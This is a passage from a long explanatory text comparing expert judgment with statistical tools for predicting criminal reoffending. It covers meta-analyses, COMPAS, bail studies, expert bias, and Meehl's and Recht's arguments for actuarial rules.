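The last four features had no reliable relation to sexual reoffending, and results varied between studies by about as much as chance would produce. An expert who rated a man as riskier because he denied his crime was therefore relying on a fact with almost no predictive value. Other plausible signs, including loneliness, low self-esteem and having been sexually abused as a child, were no better. Lack of empathy was weakly related to non-sexual violence, but only three studies had examined this. The unusually high figure for failing to comply with supervision also comes from few studies, and Hanson and Morton-Bourgon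 warn that such values tend to shrink as more data are collected.

Denial may predict so little because people deny crimes for many reasons, including shame, fear of losing their family and hope of winning an appeal. A man can also express remorse because he knows the parole board expects it. And the causes of a first sexual offence may differ from the causes of a later one.

Experts may give these signs too much weight because they confuse blame with risk. A man who feels nothing for his victim seems worse than one who misbehaved at school, so he may also seem more dangerous. In-Mind's *Risk assessment tools and criminal reoffending* describes a study of 151 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in the Netherlands. They gave more weight to lack of empathy and lack of motivation for treatment than to better but less morally charged predictors, such as never having had an intimate relationship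 or having behaved badly at school.

A whole profession can share a mistaken belief of this kind. The same In-Mind article describes Thomas, whom a Dutch court convicted in 1993 of an arson that injured nobody and sentenced to four years in prison followed by compulsory treatment. Many professionals at the time believed that arsonists were deeply disturbed, sexually perverse and very likely to reoffend. The experts judged him too dangerous to release, and he remained in confinement until 2008. According to the article, a risk tool would probably have rated him low risk, though nobody can know what he would have done if released earlier.

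### What the interview adds

Interviewing someone can make a forecast about them worse, though most experts would be reluctant to judge a person they had not met, and critics attacked Grigson for doing so. In *Belief in the Unstructured Interview* (2013), Jason Dana, Robyn Dawes and Nathaniel Peterson asked students to predict other students' grades for a semester. Each participant received useful background information, including earlier grades, and interviewed one of the students. Their predictions were less accurate for the student they had interviewed.

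In one version of the experiment, the interviewees secretly chose their answers by a random rule, so the answers carried no information. Their interviewers formed impressions just as confidently as those who had heard real answers. In a later experiment, people said they would rather have a random interview than none. Dana and colleagues concluded that interviewers can make sense of almost anything they hear, and that the resulting impressions distract them from better information.

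An interviewer's useless impressions can make forecasts of reoffending less accurate. Suppose that prisoners' records correlate with reoffending at 0.30, and that the interviewer's impressions are unrelated to both. If the interviewer gives records and impressions equal weight, the forecasts correlate with reoffending at only 0.30 ÷ √2, or about 0.21. The interviewer knows more about the prisoners than their records show, and feels surer, but predicts less well than someone using the records alone.

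Students guessing grades are in a very different position from psychiatrists judging murderers, and an experienced interviewer may ask better questions. But the Pennsylvania parole interviewers were experienced, and their ratings had almost no relation to failure on parole. An interview can supply facts that the file lacks, such as where the prisoner plans to live, but interviewers give too much weight to their general impressions.

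Some prisoners are also good at making a favourable impression. Stephen Porter, Leanne ten Brinke and Kevin Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, studied the records of 310 men in a Canadian federal prison. Psychopathy is a lasting pattern of charm, manipulation, lack of remorse and reckless antisocial behaviour. Men who scored high on it had committed more crimes and did worse after release, yet they were about two and a half times as likely as the others to obtain conditional release. The most likely explanation is that they persuaded the people deciding on their release. The researchers worked only from records, so they could not observe any persuasion at the hearings.

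### Pressure on the expert

In many trials, the prosecution and the defence each hire an expert, and the two often disagree. This alone does not prove bias, because lawyers may look for experts who already hold the view they want. To rule out that explanation, Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, assigned the sides themselves. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same case files, and led some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

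The experts scored each offender on two standard instruments, and those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap was 0.85 standard deviations, which means that a prosecution expert would give the higher score in nearly three out of four pairings with a defence expert.

These experts were following written scoring rules, and an expert who gives a free opinion has more room for bias. In-Mind's article, which reviews several studies of the effect, supports this. It reports that the bias is larger for items that need judgment, such as an offender's attitudes, but is still measurable on scales made up of plain facts, such as the number of earlier offences. The article takes the view that the experts do not distort their scores deliberately.

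Experts can also feel pressure when no client is paying them. If a released patient kills someone, the public may blame the psychiatrist who thought him safe, whereas few people hear about a harmless patient who stays locked up. In *Barefoot*, Blackmun cited Monahan and others for the view that fear of blame leads psychiatrists to predict violence too often.

### When expert intuition can be trusted

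Experts in some other fields have reliable intuitions. Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who studied errors of judgment, and Gary Klein, who studied good snap decisions by fire commanders, set out to learn why their research seemed to conflict. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that intuition can be trusted when two conditions are met. The situation must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Fire commanders and nurses who care for premature babies often meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-range political forecasters do not. They added that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people feel sure of their intuitions whether or not they have had a chance to learn from their mistakes.

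Forecasting violence partly meets the first condition, since past violence, age and drinking are somewhat related to later violence. It usually fails the second because, as Viljoen and colleagues note, practising clinicians seldom, if ever, learn whether their forecasts were right. Finding out would take years, and clinicians never find out when the person stays locked up.

Long experience cannot make up for not knowing whether past predictions were right. Grigson told the jury that he had examined between 30,000 and 40,000 people, but examining people does not reveal what they did afterwards. Holbrook recognized this problem and testified that he had taken a post in the Texas prison system partly to observe the people he had evaluated and confirm that his opinions had been accurate. But he could observe only people who were in prison, and good behaviour there does not show how someone would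 behave outside.

In Mossman's figures, clinicians forecast violence about as accurately over a few days as over several years. The average AUC was 0.69 for forecasts over three to seven days, 0.72 over one to six months and 0.67 over three to five years, and the differences are within the margin of error. If feedback were the whole explanation, clinicians should do better over the next few days, because ward staff soon find out whether a patient has attacked someone. One possible reason they don't is that hospital staff act on their forecasts. If a nurse expects a patient to attack someone, the ward may medicate him or watch him closely. When that prevents the attack, a correct forecast is recorded as a mistake.

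## Direct comparisons of experts and statistical tools

Clinicians can predict violence somewhat better than chance. Researchers can test whether a statistical tool does better if they have both kinds of forecast about the same people and a record of what those people later did. Few researchers have had all of this. Many of the best-known comparisons come from outside criminal justice, and others compare the accuracy of experts in one group of studies with that of tools in another.

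### Reviews across many fields

Meehl collected about twenty comparisons for his 1954 book, including the one between Burgess's parole table and two prison psychiatrists. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. Counting ties in the formula's favour makes sense for an agency choosing between the two, because a clerk can apply a formula and a psychiatrist's time is expensive, but a tie doesn't show that the formula is more accurate.

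In 2000 William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were on average about 10% more accurate than experts. Meehl, in a later preface to his book that Pollock quotes, wrote that no more than 5% of these studies favoured the clinician. Few of the studies were about reoffending. Tan, Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions*, point out that only three of those recorded accuracy, and in all three the experts and the formula were about equally accurate.

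*The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Ægisdóttir, White and colleagues, 2006) pooled 67 studies of predictions by mental health practitioners, published over 56 years, and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. In the most rigorous studies, which supplied 48 of the 92 results, statistical methods had a 13% advantage. Ægisdóttir and colleagues called the evidence "not overwhelming" and urged both sides of the dispute to be more temperate.

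In both reviews, the formulas' advantage over clinicians depended on what the clinicians knew. Grove's team found that clinicians did especially badly against formulas when they had only an interview. Ægisdóttir's team found a smaller gap when clinicians also knew the base rate. A clinician who learns that only one patient in ten becomes violent can stop predicting violence for a third of patients, and that alone prevents many mistakes.

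Hundreds of studies of risk assessment cite these two reviews in support of tools, but Viljoen and colleagues counted ten or fewer studies of offending in each. The rest covered subjects such as vocational assessment and psychiatric diagnosis. The offending studies mostly tested formulas that researchers had made for the study and that no court or prison used.

### Sexual offenders

Researchers have much more data on sexual offenders. *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) combined 577 results from 79 samples of male offenders in ten countries. It excluded results from the samples used to develop each tool, because chance patterns in those samples can make a tool look more accurate than it is. Over an average of just under six years, 12.4% of the men had a recorded new sexual offence, 17.5% a new violent offence (including sexual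 offences), and 30.1% a new offence of any kind.

The table gives the gap between reoffenders and other men in standard deviations. The AUC implied by each gap is in brackets, again assuming bell curves of equal width.

| Type of reoffending | Actuarial tools built to predict it | Structured judgment | Unstructured judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.70 (0.69), 55 studies | 0.42 (0.62), 5 studies | 0.43 (0.62), 9 studies |
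| Violent, including sexual | 0.85 (0.73), 10 studies | 0.31 (0.59), 3 studies | 0.18 (0.55), 4 studies |
| Any | 1.13 (0.79), 3 studies | 0.24 (0.57), 8 studies | 0.22 (0.56), 8 studies |

Two of these averages leave out a study with an extreme result. Including it raises the average for structured judgment to 0.57 for sexual reoffending, and for unstructured judgment to 0.30 for violence. The actuarial tools still have the highest averages for all three types of reoffending. Their largest lead, for any new offence, is based on only three studies of the tools.

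The tools were most accurate at predicting the type of reoffending they were designed to predict. Scales designed for sexual reoffending reached only 0.52 when used to predict violence in general, compared with 0.85 for scales designed for violence. The method of choosing items mattered much less. Scales with items from theories of offending predicted sexual reoffending about as well (0.66) as scales with items from statistical searches (0.70).

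Hanson and Morton-Bourgon gave no figure for scores that an evaluator had adjusted up or down, because too few researchers had studied them. They enlarged the review in 2009 and, according to Viljoen and colleagues, again concluded that structured assessments were more accurate than unstructured opinion, whatever the design of the study. Actuarial tools improved on unstructured opinion more than structured judgment did.

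One weakness of the comparison with experts is that the assessments are old. The experts made their assessments of sexual reoffending between 1970 and 1998, with a median year of 1984, and almost none of them had access to an actuarial tool or knew much of the research on what predicts reoffending. A psychologist who has read that research might do better, and Hanson and Morton-Bourgon note that few studies had examined current practice.

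The second weakness is that the figures for tools and for experts come mostly from different groups of offenders. Even a single tool can give very different results in different places. Static-99's average gap for sexual reoffending was 0.94 in British studies, 0.69 in American ones and 0.58 in Canadian ones, perhaps because Britain keeps better national criminal records. The difference between Britain and Canada, 0.36, is larger than the 0.27 between the actuarial tools and unstructured judgment in the first row of the table. If the experts worked in places with poorer records, the difference in records would explain some of the tools' lead.

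### Objections to the older evidence

Viljoen and colleagues (2021) examined how well the research supports the claim that tools predict better than experts. They searched 15 databases and found nine systematic reviews, six of them meta-analyses, that compared structured with unstructured judgments of risk. Comparing tools with unaided experts was not the main aim of any of the nine. The team then examined the 46 original studies of unstructured judgment that these reviews relied on, which covered 11,174 people. Nearly two-thirds of the studies dated from the 1980s or earlier.

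Only 12 of the 46 studies compared experts with a risk assessment tool on the same people. Another nine compared experts with a statistical model made for research, and the remaining 25 contained no statistical forecast.

Only 15 of the 46 studies recorded the expert's forecast. In 19, the researchers inferred it from a legal decision, assuming for example that someone recommended for release must have seemed safe. In the other 12, they used a stand-in such as a general prognosis or whether the patient had finished treatment. A legal decision is a poor substitute for a forecast. A judge may imprison a man she considers harmless because his crime was grave, or release one she considers dangerous because the jail is full. Treating these decisions as forecasts makes her forecasting look worse than it is.

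Viljoen and colleagues rated 41 of the 46 studies (89%) as having a high risk of bias. These ratings also required judgment, and the raters at first agreed poorly on several items. The team clarified the instructions and rated those items again, but the overall figure did not change.

Some of the flaws favoured the statistical side. Nine of the ten studies that the team rated on this point had not tested the statistical model on new people. In Mossman's 1994 data, statistical models had an average AUC of 0.89 on the people used to build them and 0.71 on others. The experts were also usually making forecasts as part of their work, so they could prevent some of the violence they expected, which would make their forecasts look wrong. Researchers produced all the structured ratings purely for study, and nobody acted on them.

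Other flaws favoured the experts. In four studies, clinicians saw the results of standard psychological tests before giving their supposedly unstructured opinions. In the 12 studies that tested a tool and an expert side by side, researchers generally compared the two results by eye, without testing whether chance could explain the difference. This could have misled them in favour of either the tool or the expert.

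All six pooled reviews favoured structured methods, and in five of them the difference was statistically significant for at least one type of offending. Even so, Viljoen and colleagues judged that the evidence was not "good enough" by the standards medicine applies to prognostic tests. They said they expected better research to confirm that tools are more accurate.

### Both methods on the same people

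In one of the more careful comparisons, from 1996, Gardner, Lidz and colleagues returned to a group of psychiatric emergency patients in Pittsburgh. Clinicians had predicted violence by these patients somewhat better than chance, but a statistical forecast was more accurate.

In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) carried out the review that the 2021 article had called for. They registered their methods in advance, which limits researchers' freedom to choose the analysis that gives the neatest answer, and included only studies that compared a tool directly with unstructured judgment. They found 31 studies, with 169 results from 45,673 judgments of risk.

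The 169 results came from 31 studies, many of which supplied several results, and results from the same study tend to resemble one another. The analysis used a three-level statistical model to account for this. Without it, a study that reported a dozen results could count as much as a dozen separate studies.

The tools' total scores predicted violent, sexual and any offending significantly better than unstructured judgment did. This advantage held when the researchers took each study's risk of bias into account, and it did not depend on the type of people assessed, the setting or the measure of reoffending.

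The 2025 review's result largely answers the objection that researchers had tested tools on one group of people and experts on another. It also suggests that poor studies are unlikely to explain all of the advantage found earlier for tools, although a statistical correction for bias is only as good as the ratings it uses. However, the result concerns total scores. An official who sees a score may still decide differently, and the review does not show that her decisions would be as accurate as the score.

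### Lay people and COMPAS

In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid reported that people with no training in criminal justice could forecast reoffending as well as COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a commercial tool used by American courts that scores each defendant from 1 to 10. Its vendor publishes little about how it works. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine* that researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a weighted sum of facts, much like the older actuarial tools.

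Dressel and Farid drew 1,000 defendants from records collected by the news organisation ProPublica. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, gave them a short description of each defendant, and asked whether that person would reoffend within two years. Twenty participants judged each defendant, and the majority view counted as the forecast. The majority was correct for 67.0% of defendants. COMPAS was correct for 65.2%, with a score of five or more counting as a forecast of reoffending. The difference was not statistically significant. A second group, who were also told each defendant's race, was correct for 66.5%.

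Tan and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the tie between COMPAS and the participants did not depend on the choice of cut-off, because their AUCs were also almost equal (0.70 and 0.71). But the two often misjudged different defendants.

| Outcome | Share of defendants |
|---|---|
| Both right | 49.0% |
| Only COMPAS right | 16.2% |
| Only the participants right | 15.9% |
| Both wrong | 18.9% |

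The participants were more accurate than COMPAS for defendants who went on to reoffend and less accurate for those who did not. Both sets of predictions depended mostly on age and the number of earlier offences. Defendants whom both correctly predicted would reoffend had 7.9 earlier offences on average and were about 30 years old. Those whom both correctly predicted would not reoffend averaged 0.34 earlier offences and were about 40. Both were wrong about reoffenders whose age and record resembled those of non-reoffenders, and vice versa.

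Because people and COMPAS make different mistakes, combining their forecasts might improve on either alone. Tan and colleagues tried this on the 32% of defendants about whom the two disagreed. Their best combined model had an AUC of 0.60 for this group, compared with 0.59 for a model that used only the participants' forecasts and the facts about each defendant.

Lay participants who were not told defendants' race still wrongly forecast reoffending more often for black defendants than for white defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, they made this error for 45% of black defendants and 25% of white defendants, compared with 39% and 31% for COMPAS. Part of the wider gap may be because participants gave more weight to earlier offences than COMPAS did, and heavier policing of black Americans leaves them with longer records. The gap was narrower among participants who were told defendants'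 race, at 41% and 32%.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues repeated Dressel and Farid's experiment in 2020. Under similar conditions, people and algorithms again did about equally well. The algorithms outperformed people when participants no longer learned immediately whether each forecast was right, and also when participants received more information, closer to what a court has.

Removing feedback matters because Dressel and Farid's participants each made 50 forecasts and learned the correct answer after every one. This feedback can teach people roughly how many defendants reoffend and show them that those with long records are more likely to do so. Practising clinicians hardly ever get such feedback. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it probably explains why the lay forecasters did well. They cite another experiment without immediate feedback, by Biswas and colleagues, in which people were considerably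 less accurate.

The short descriptions also helped the participants, who saw the same few relevant facts about every defendant, in the same form. In Meehl's terms, the experimenters had already collected the information, and with only a few facts to combine, people had few chances to make mistakes. A judge gets police reports, victims' statements and loosely written clinical assessments, which vary from case to case and include much that is irrelevant to risk. When more facts are available, an algorithm can give a useful one a little extra weight, while a person may focus on one that is vivid but useless.

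The original experiment also used the majority vote of twenty people. Individual hunches and moments of inattention tend to cancel out in a group that size, whereas a judge or parole examiner usually makes the forecast alone.

Dressel and Farid's finding is therefore weak evidence about unaided judgment in a courtroom, but it remains a fair criticism of COMPAS, because a commercial tool ought to predict reoffending better than a majority vote of people who have read a short description of each defendant.

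### Judges deciding bail

None of these participants was a judge. Comparing judges with a tool is difficult because judges consider things besides risk, so their decisions do not show their forecasts. Also, nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, whose 2018 study Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, reduced both problems. They chose bail decisions in a place where the law told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested. Cases there went to judges at random, and some judges were much stricter than others. A strict judge jails some defendants whom a lenient judge would have released, so the researchers could use the later conduct of the lenient judges' defendants to estimate how those jailed defendants would have behaved if released. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried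 a range of assumptions.

Their machine-learning algorithm showed that the judges were poor at telling high risks from moderate ones. They released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed additional people from every level of risk instead of concentrating on the riskiest. In simulations, following the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced the number jailed by up to 41.9% without more crime. Crime here mostly meant failure to appear in court. Ashesh Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges were trying to achieve, and estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic errors in predicting misconduct.

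Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result with a tool that courts use. The Public Safety Assessment is a simple scale of nine factors for decisions before trial. They compared its recommendations with the decisions of judges, who could release a defendant on a promise to return, require a small cash bond or require a large one. The tool misclassified more defendants than the judges did, and it more often labeled people who would not have reoffended as risks.

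The two results can both be right, because the tools were different. Kleinberg's team trained an elaborate model on the data they were studying, whereas the Public Safety Assessment adds up a few rounded weights. Recommendations also depend on the cutoffs that a tool's designers chose between risk levels. If the cutoff for a cash bond is too low, the recommendations will be harsh even when the tool ranks defendants correctly.

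### How large the advantage is

Unstructured judgment had an AUC of about 0.56 to 0.64 in the pooled reviews that Viljoen and colleagues examined in 2021, except for Mossman's higher figure for violence. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 from a review of six tools for pretrial decisions. A second review found AUCs of 0.57 to 0.75 for sentencing tools in studies of more than 500 people. The weakest tools, or good tools in unfavourable settings, therefore predict no better than an ordinary expert.

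The practical effect of a typical advantage is easier to see in numbers of people. Suppose 1,000 men leave prison after sexual offences and 124 of them commit another, the rate in Hanson and Morton-Bourgon's review. An official has to pick the 200 men with the highest risk. If the ratings follow the bell curves assumed in the table above, each method would perform as follows.

| Method of choosing the 200 | Reoffenders among them | Men who would not reoffend |
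|---|---|---|
| At random | 25 | 175 |
| Unstructured judgment | 39 | 161 |
| Actuarial tool | 50 | 150 |

The tool would find 11 more reoffenders than the expert, who would find 14 more than random selection would. Three-quarters of the men the tool singled out would still have no new sexual offence on record.

*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* is mainly concerned with false alarms on this scale, and calls it an oversimplification to say that modern tools are more accurate than clinicians. According to Palo Alto University, an average of 41% of people classed as high risk by tools for violent offending go on to commit a violent offence. Base rates differ too much to compare this figure directly with Monahan's one in three, but false alarms clearly remain common.

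In some other fields, statistical tools have almost no advantage over experts. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a review of 41 medical studies, compares doctors' forecasts of how patients will fare with those of statistical models. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Thirty-nine of the studies had a high risk of bias, so this result is no more secure than the older evidence on offenders. Such a small difference is plausible, though, because many doctors find out within days or weeks how their patients fared.

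## Why a statistical rule usually wins on average

Much of the statistical tools' advantage is mathematical. When researchers judge forecasts by their average accuracy, the best forecast for people with the same record is the rate at which such people reoffend, and an actuarial table estimates that rate. An expert can beat the table only by knowing something useful that the record leaves out. Experts also lose accuracy because they weigh the same facts inconsistently.

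### People with the same record

Recht takes his argument from statistical decision theory, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. He begins with the contest as Meehl defined it. The possible outcomes are few and known in advance, such as reoffending or not reoffending within three years. The expert and the rule use the same recorded facts, and two people with identical records must receive the same forecast. After the follow-up period, each forecast is scored, and whichever has the better average score, the expert or the rule, wins.

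Since people with the same record get the same forecast, the average can be worked out group by group:

average score = sum over all groups of (n ÷ N) × [q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)]

N is the number of people, n is the number in one group, q is the share of that group who reoffended, and p is the forecast for the group. S(p, 1) is the forecast's score for someone who reoffends, and S(p, 0) is its score for someone who does not. The group's size affects only its weight in the total score. For a given scoring method, the best forecast for a group therefore depends only on its reoffending rate.

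A common scoring method is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with reoffending counted as 1 and not reoffending as 0. Lower is better. For one group, the average Brier score is:

q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second term is zero when the forecast equals the group's reoffending rate, and it grows as the forecast moves away from that rate. Recht notes that the group's rate is also the best forecast under every other "proper" scoring rule, meaning one that rewards forecasters for stating the true probability.

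### One hundred men

Suppose that 100 men have the same record and 30 of them reoffend. The table shows how four forecasters would do.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Actuarial table | 0.3 for every man | 0.21 |
| Expert with no extra information | 0.1 or 0.5 at random, half the time each | 0.25 |
| Expert with some extra information | 0.1 for 50 men, of whom 10 reoffend; 0.5 for 50 men, of whom 20 reoffend | 0.21 |
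| Expert with more extra information | 0.1 for 50 men, of whom 5 reoffend; 0.5 for 50 men, of whom 25 reoffend | 0.17 |

The actuarial table scores 0.21, the average squared error when its forecast is off by 0.7 for 30 men and by 0.3 for the other 70. The expert who guesses scores 0.04 worse, although his forecasts also average 0.3. The last expert scores 0.04 better because he can correctly divide the men into a 10% group and a 50% group.

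The third expert has correctly identified the riskier group, but the true rates in his two groups are 20% and 40%, so his forecasts double the real difference. This exaggeration cancels the whole benefit of what he knows. If he had said 0.2 and 0.4, he would have scored 0.20. Experts with modest skill and strong opinions make the same mistake. A psychiatrist who declared all 100 men certain to reoffend, as Grigson did of Barefoot, would score 0.70.

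Recht's proof covers forecasters who use only the recorded facts, so he goes a little too far in writing that statistical rules are more accurate "almost by definition". The proof doesn't cover an expert who has also met the person being assessed, and experiments are needed to find out whether the meeting helps. Grove and Meehl report that in most of the 136 studies that Grove's team pooled, the clinicians had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than the clinicians. Even so, the clinicians rarely did better than the formula.

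A 1943 study by Sarbin of 162 first-year students at the University of Minnesota is typical. A clerk predicted each student's grades from an equation with two items, high school rank and a college aptitude score. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had those two figures, other test scores, an eight-page form about the student's life and an interview. The counsellors' predictions correlated with grades at 0.69 for women and 0.35 for men, compared with 0.70 and 0.45 for the equation. Grove and Meehl call the gap for men significant. Meehl's 1954 book, in the extracts that Pollock gives, does not, and with only 73 men chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The counsellors were no more accurate than the equation for either group, despite having more information.

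### Judges who do not follow their own rules

A psychologist who reads the same file twice, a month apart, may reach two different opinions. Tiredness, boredom and distraction affect the judgment but have nothing to do with the person in the file, so they make forecasts less accurate on average.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, found a way to measure how much accuracy clinicians lose by being inconsistent. He used ratings that Meehl had collected from 29 clinical psychologists. Each had studied the scores of 861 psychiatric patients on the 11 scales of the MMPI, a long personality questionnaire, and rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic (out of touch with reality) rather than neurotic (an older label for milder disorders such as anxiety). For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scales to match that psychologist's ratings as closely as possible,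 without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The resulting formula applied the psychologist's usual weights consistently, but it left out any skill the psychologist had in reading patterns that a weighted sum cannot express.

Goldberg then compared both with the diagnoses, and 25 of the 29 copies were more accurate than the psychologists they were based on. Grove and Meehl say that this was true of every clinician, but Goldberg's figures show that only for the 200 patients from one of the seven hospitals and clinics. The margin was small, with an average correlation of 0.31 for the copies and 0.28 for the psychologists. The advantage held when copies fitted to 123 patients were tested on the other 738, where they were more accurate than 79% of the psychologists.

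An equation from earlier research on judgment explains where the difference comes from. A judge's accuracy equals the copy's accuracy, multiplied by how closely the judge's ratings follow the copy, plus whatever the judge gains from patterns that the copy misses. With Goldberg's averages, this gives:

0.31 × 0.77 + 0.046 ≈ 0.28

The psychologists lost about 0.07 in accuracy by departing from their own usual weights, but regained about 0.05 because some of those departures reflected real patterns in the scales. So they did have the subtle skill that clinicians often claim, but it was not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

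Inconsistency still explains only a small part of the gap between people and formulas. A simple formula from Goldberg's earlier work on these patients, which adds three of the scales and subtracts two, had a correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best psychologist. Replacing a typical psychologist with a formula that copied his judgments closed only 0.03 of a 0.16 gap. Most of the rest came from better weights, although the simple formula may look slightly better than it is because it was developed on the same patients.

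Dawes (1972), in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*, found that randomly weighted sums also predict better than real judges. The psychologists may therefore have contributed little to the copies of their judgments beyond knowing whether a higher score on each scale made the outcome more or less likely.

Averaging several experts' ratings also removes inconsistency. The pooled rating of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35, slightly better than the 0.33 for the statistical copy of that rating. Pooling had left little inconsistency for the copy to remove. However, this method requires all 29 psychologists to read every file.

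Meehl's book, as Pollock excerpts it, gives a starker example of the same weakness, in which skilled readers could recognise the relevant facts but could not combine them. The readers rated several fairly complex factors in clients' first interviews, and a crude index of those ratings correlated at 0.52 with the clients' later "movement", or progress, in a new sample of 47. When the same readers predicted progress directly, their predictions had no accuracy and they did not agree with one another.

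### The professor's broken leg

The best-known argument for letting an expert overrule a formula comes from Meehl himself. Suppose a sociologist has an equation for predicting who will go to the cinema, and it gives Professor X an 84% chance of going this Friday. The sociologist then learns that Professor X broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, and so should no longer rely on the 84% figure. The equation leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to be worth including. Grove and Meehl concede that rare facts can still matter, since there may be many kinds of them, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases.

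Meehl replied that "this case is different" is itself a forecast whose accuracy can be checked, and that in this sense "always the actuary will have the final word". An agency can collect all the cases in which an expert said a case was different and count how often he was right. If he did worse than the table in those cases, the agency should ignore him, however sure he feels.

Suppose that a parole examiner and a tool each make yes-or-no forecasts for 1,000 prisoners and disagree about 100 of them. They are equally accurate on the other 900, so any difference in accuracy comes from the 100, where exactly one of them is right each time. If the examiner is less accurate overall, he must have been right in fewer than 50 of those cases. Grove and Meehl combine this arithmetic with the usual finding that experts are no better than formulas, and conclude that experts tend to be wrong when they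 depart from a formula.

Grove and Meehl also see a gap in this reasoning. An expert may disagree with a formula because he has noticed an exceptional fact, like a broken leg, or because he has weighed the ordinary facts badly that day. Suppose that in 20 of the 100 cases where the examiner disagreed with the tool, he had spotted a genuine exception, and he was right in 16 of them. The other 80 disagreements were lapses, and he happened to be right in 30. Overall, he is right in 46 cases and the tool in 54. But if he had departed from the tool only in the 20 exceptions, he would have been right in 16 of them and the tool in four, so forbidding all exceptions would lose 12 correct predictions. Grove and Meehl therefore suggest that experts should generally follow the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. Officials who overrule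 risk scores make exceptions of this kind, so researchers can now count how often those officials are right.

A threshold of that sort would let few exceptions through. The broken leg is persuasive because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that a man in a hip cast does not walk to the cinema. A burglar paralysed by a stroke would be a comparable case, but one who seems to have found religion would not, since the examiner cannot be sure that the conversion is real or that it would stop him stealing. Melton's study of 543 students, which Meehl's book reviews, also gives little support for overriding the formula. Counsellors who knew the formula's prediction of a student's grades before making their own tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, though the result was only borderline significant.

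### Allport's objection and some others

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued against applying a group's rate to an individual. Suppose that 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend. Allport thought it was a mistake to say that a particular one of them has an 80% chance of reoffending. He held that the boy has "either 100% certainty of becoming a repeater or 100% certainty of going straight", depending on the pattern of his own life, and that anyone who knew all the causes could predict his behavior perfectly.

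Allport may be right that a forecaster who knew all the causes would predict perfectly, with a Brier score of zero. But nobody knows them all, and a parole board must decide anyway. Grove and Meehl imagine a prisoner forced to play Russian roulette with one of two six-chamber revolvers, one holding one live round and the other five. He will play only once, and he will either live or die, but he would still be foolish to think that the choice made no difference. The medical statistician Bradford Hill, whom Recht quotes, pointed out in 1952 that uniqueness would undermine clinicians as well, because if no patient resembled any other, doctors could learn nothing from past patients.

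A more practical version of the objection is that an expert can work out why a particular man offends and predict from that. Grove and Meehl reply that this takes a well-supported theory, all the facts the theory requires, and accurate measures of those facts, and that no social science has any of the three. The expert must also guess whether the man will lose his job or meet his old friends again. An actuarial table requires no such guess because, if 45% of earlier men with his score reoffended, that figure already includes both those who lost their jobs and those who did not.

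Clinicians also say that they would beat the formula if they had proper feedback. The evidence on this is mixed. In an earlier study, Goldberg told judges the right answer immediately after each of 861 cases, and they still did not come close to an equation with four equally weighted items. Grove and Meehl call the objection a double standard, because information about past mistakes can also improve the formula, which would then apply the lesson every time. This is a good argument for keeping records, but it shows only that experts with feedback would be competing with a better formula, not that feedback is useless to them.

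### The conditions

The case for the statistical rule depends on five conditions:

- The possible outcomes are few, and someone has fixed them beforehand.
- The relevant facts are on record in a form that a rule can use.
- There are many past cases with known outcomes.
- The future resembles the past.
- Forecasts count as good or bad by their average score.

Predicting reoffending meets the first condition fairly well, since a follow-up study can count new arrests. Much of a prison psychologist's work does not, because a question like what would help a man stay out of trouble has no short list of answers to count. Meehl thought clinical expertise indispensable for such open-ended questions. The second condition has become easier to meet since 1954. Recht notes that language models can now process detailed health records, though missing data remain a serious problem.

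The third condition limits how finely a table can divide people. If the true rate in a group is 30%, a table that estimates it from past cases loses, on average, 0.21 divided by the number of cases. With 100 cases the loss is 0.002. With five it is 0.042, about the same as for the expert who guessed at random. Ten yes-or-no items produce 1,024 possible records, so Burgess's 3,000 men would have averaged about three per record. Grouping people by total points makes the groups large enough for stable rates, but men with quite different records then share a forecast, which leaves an expert some room to do better.

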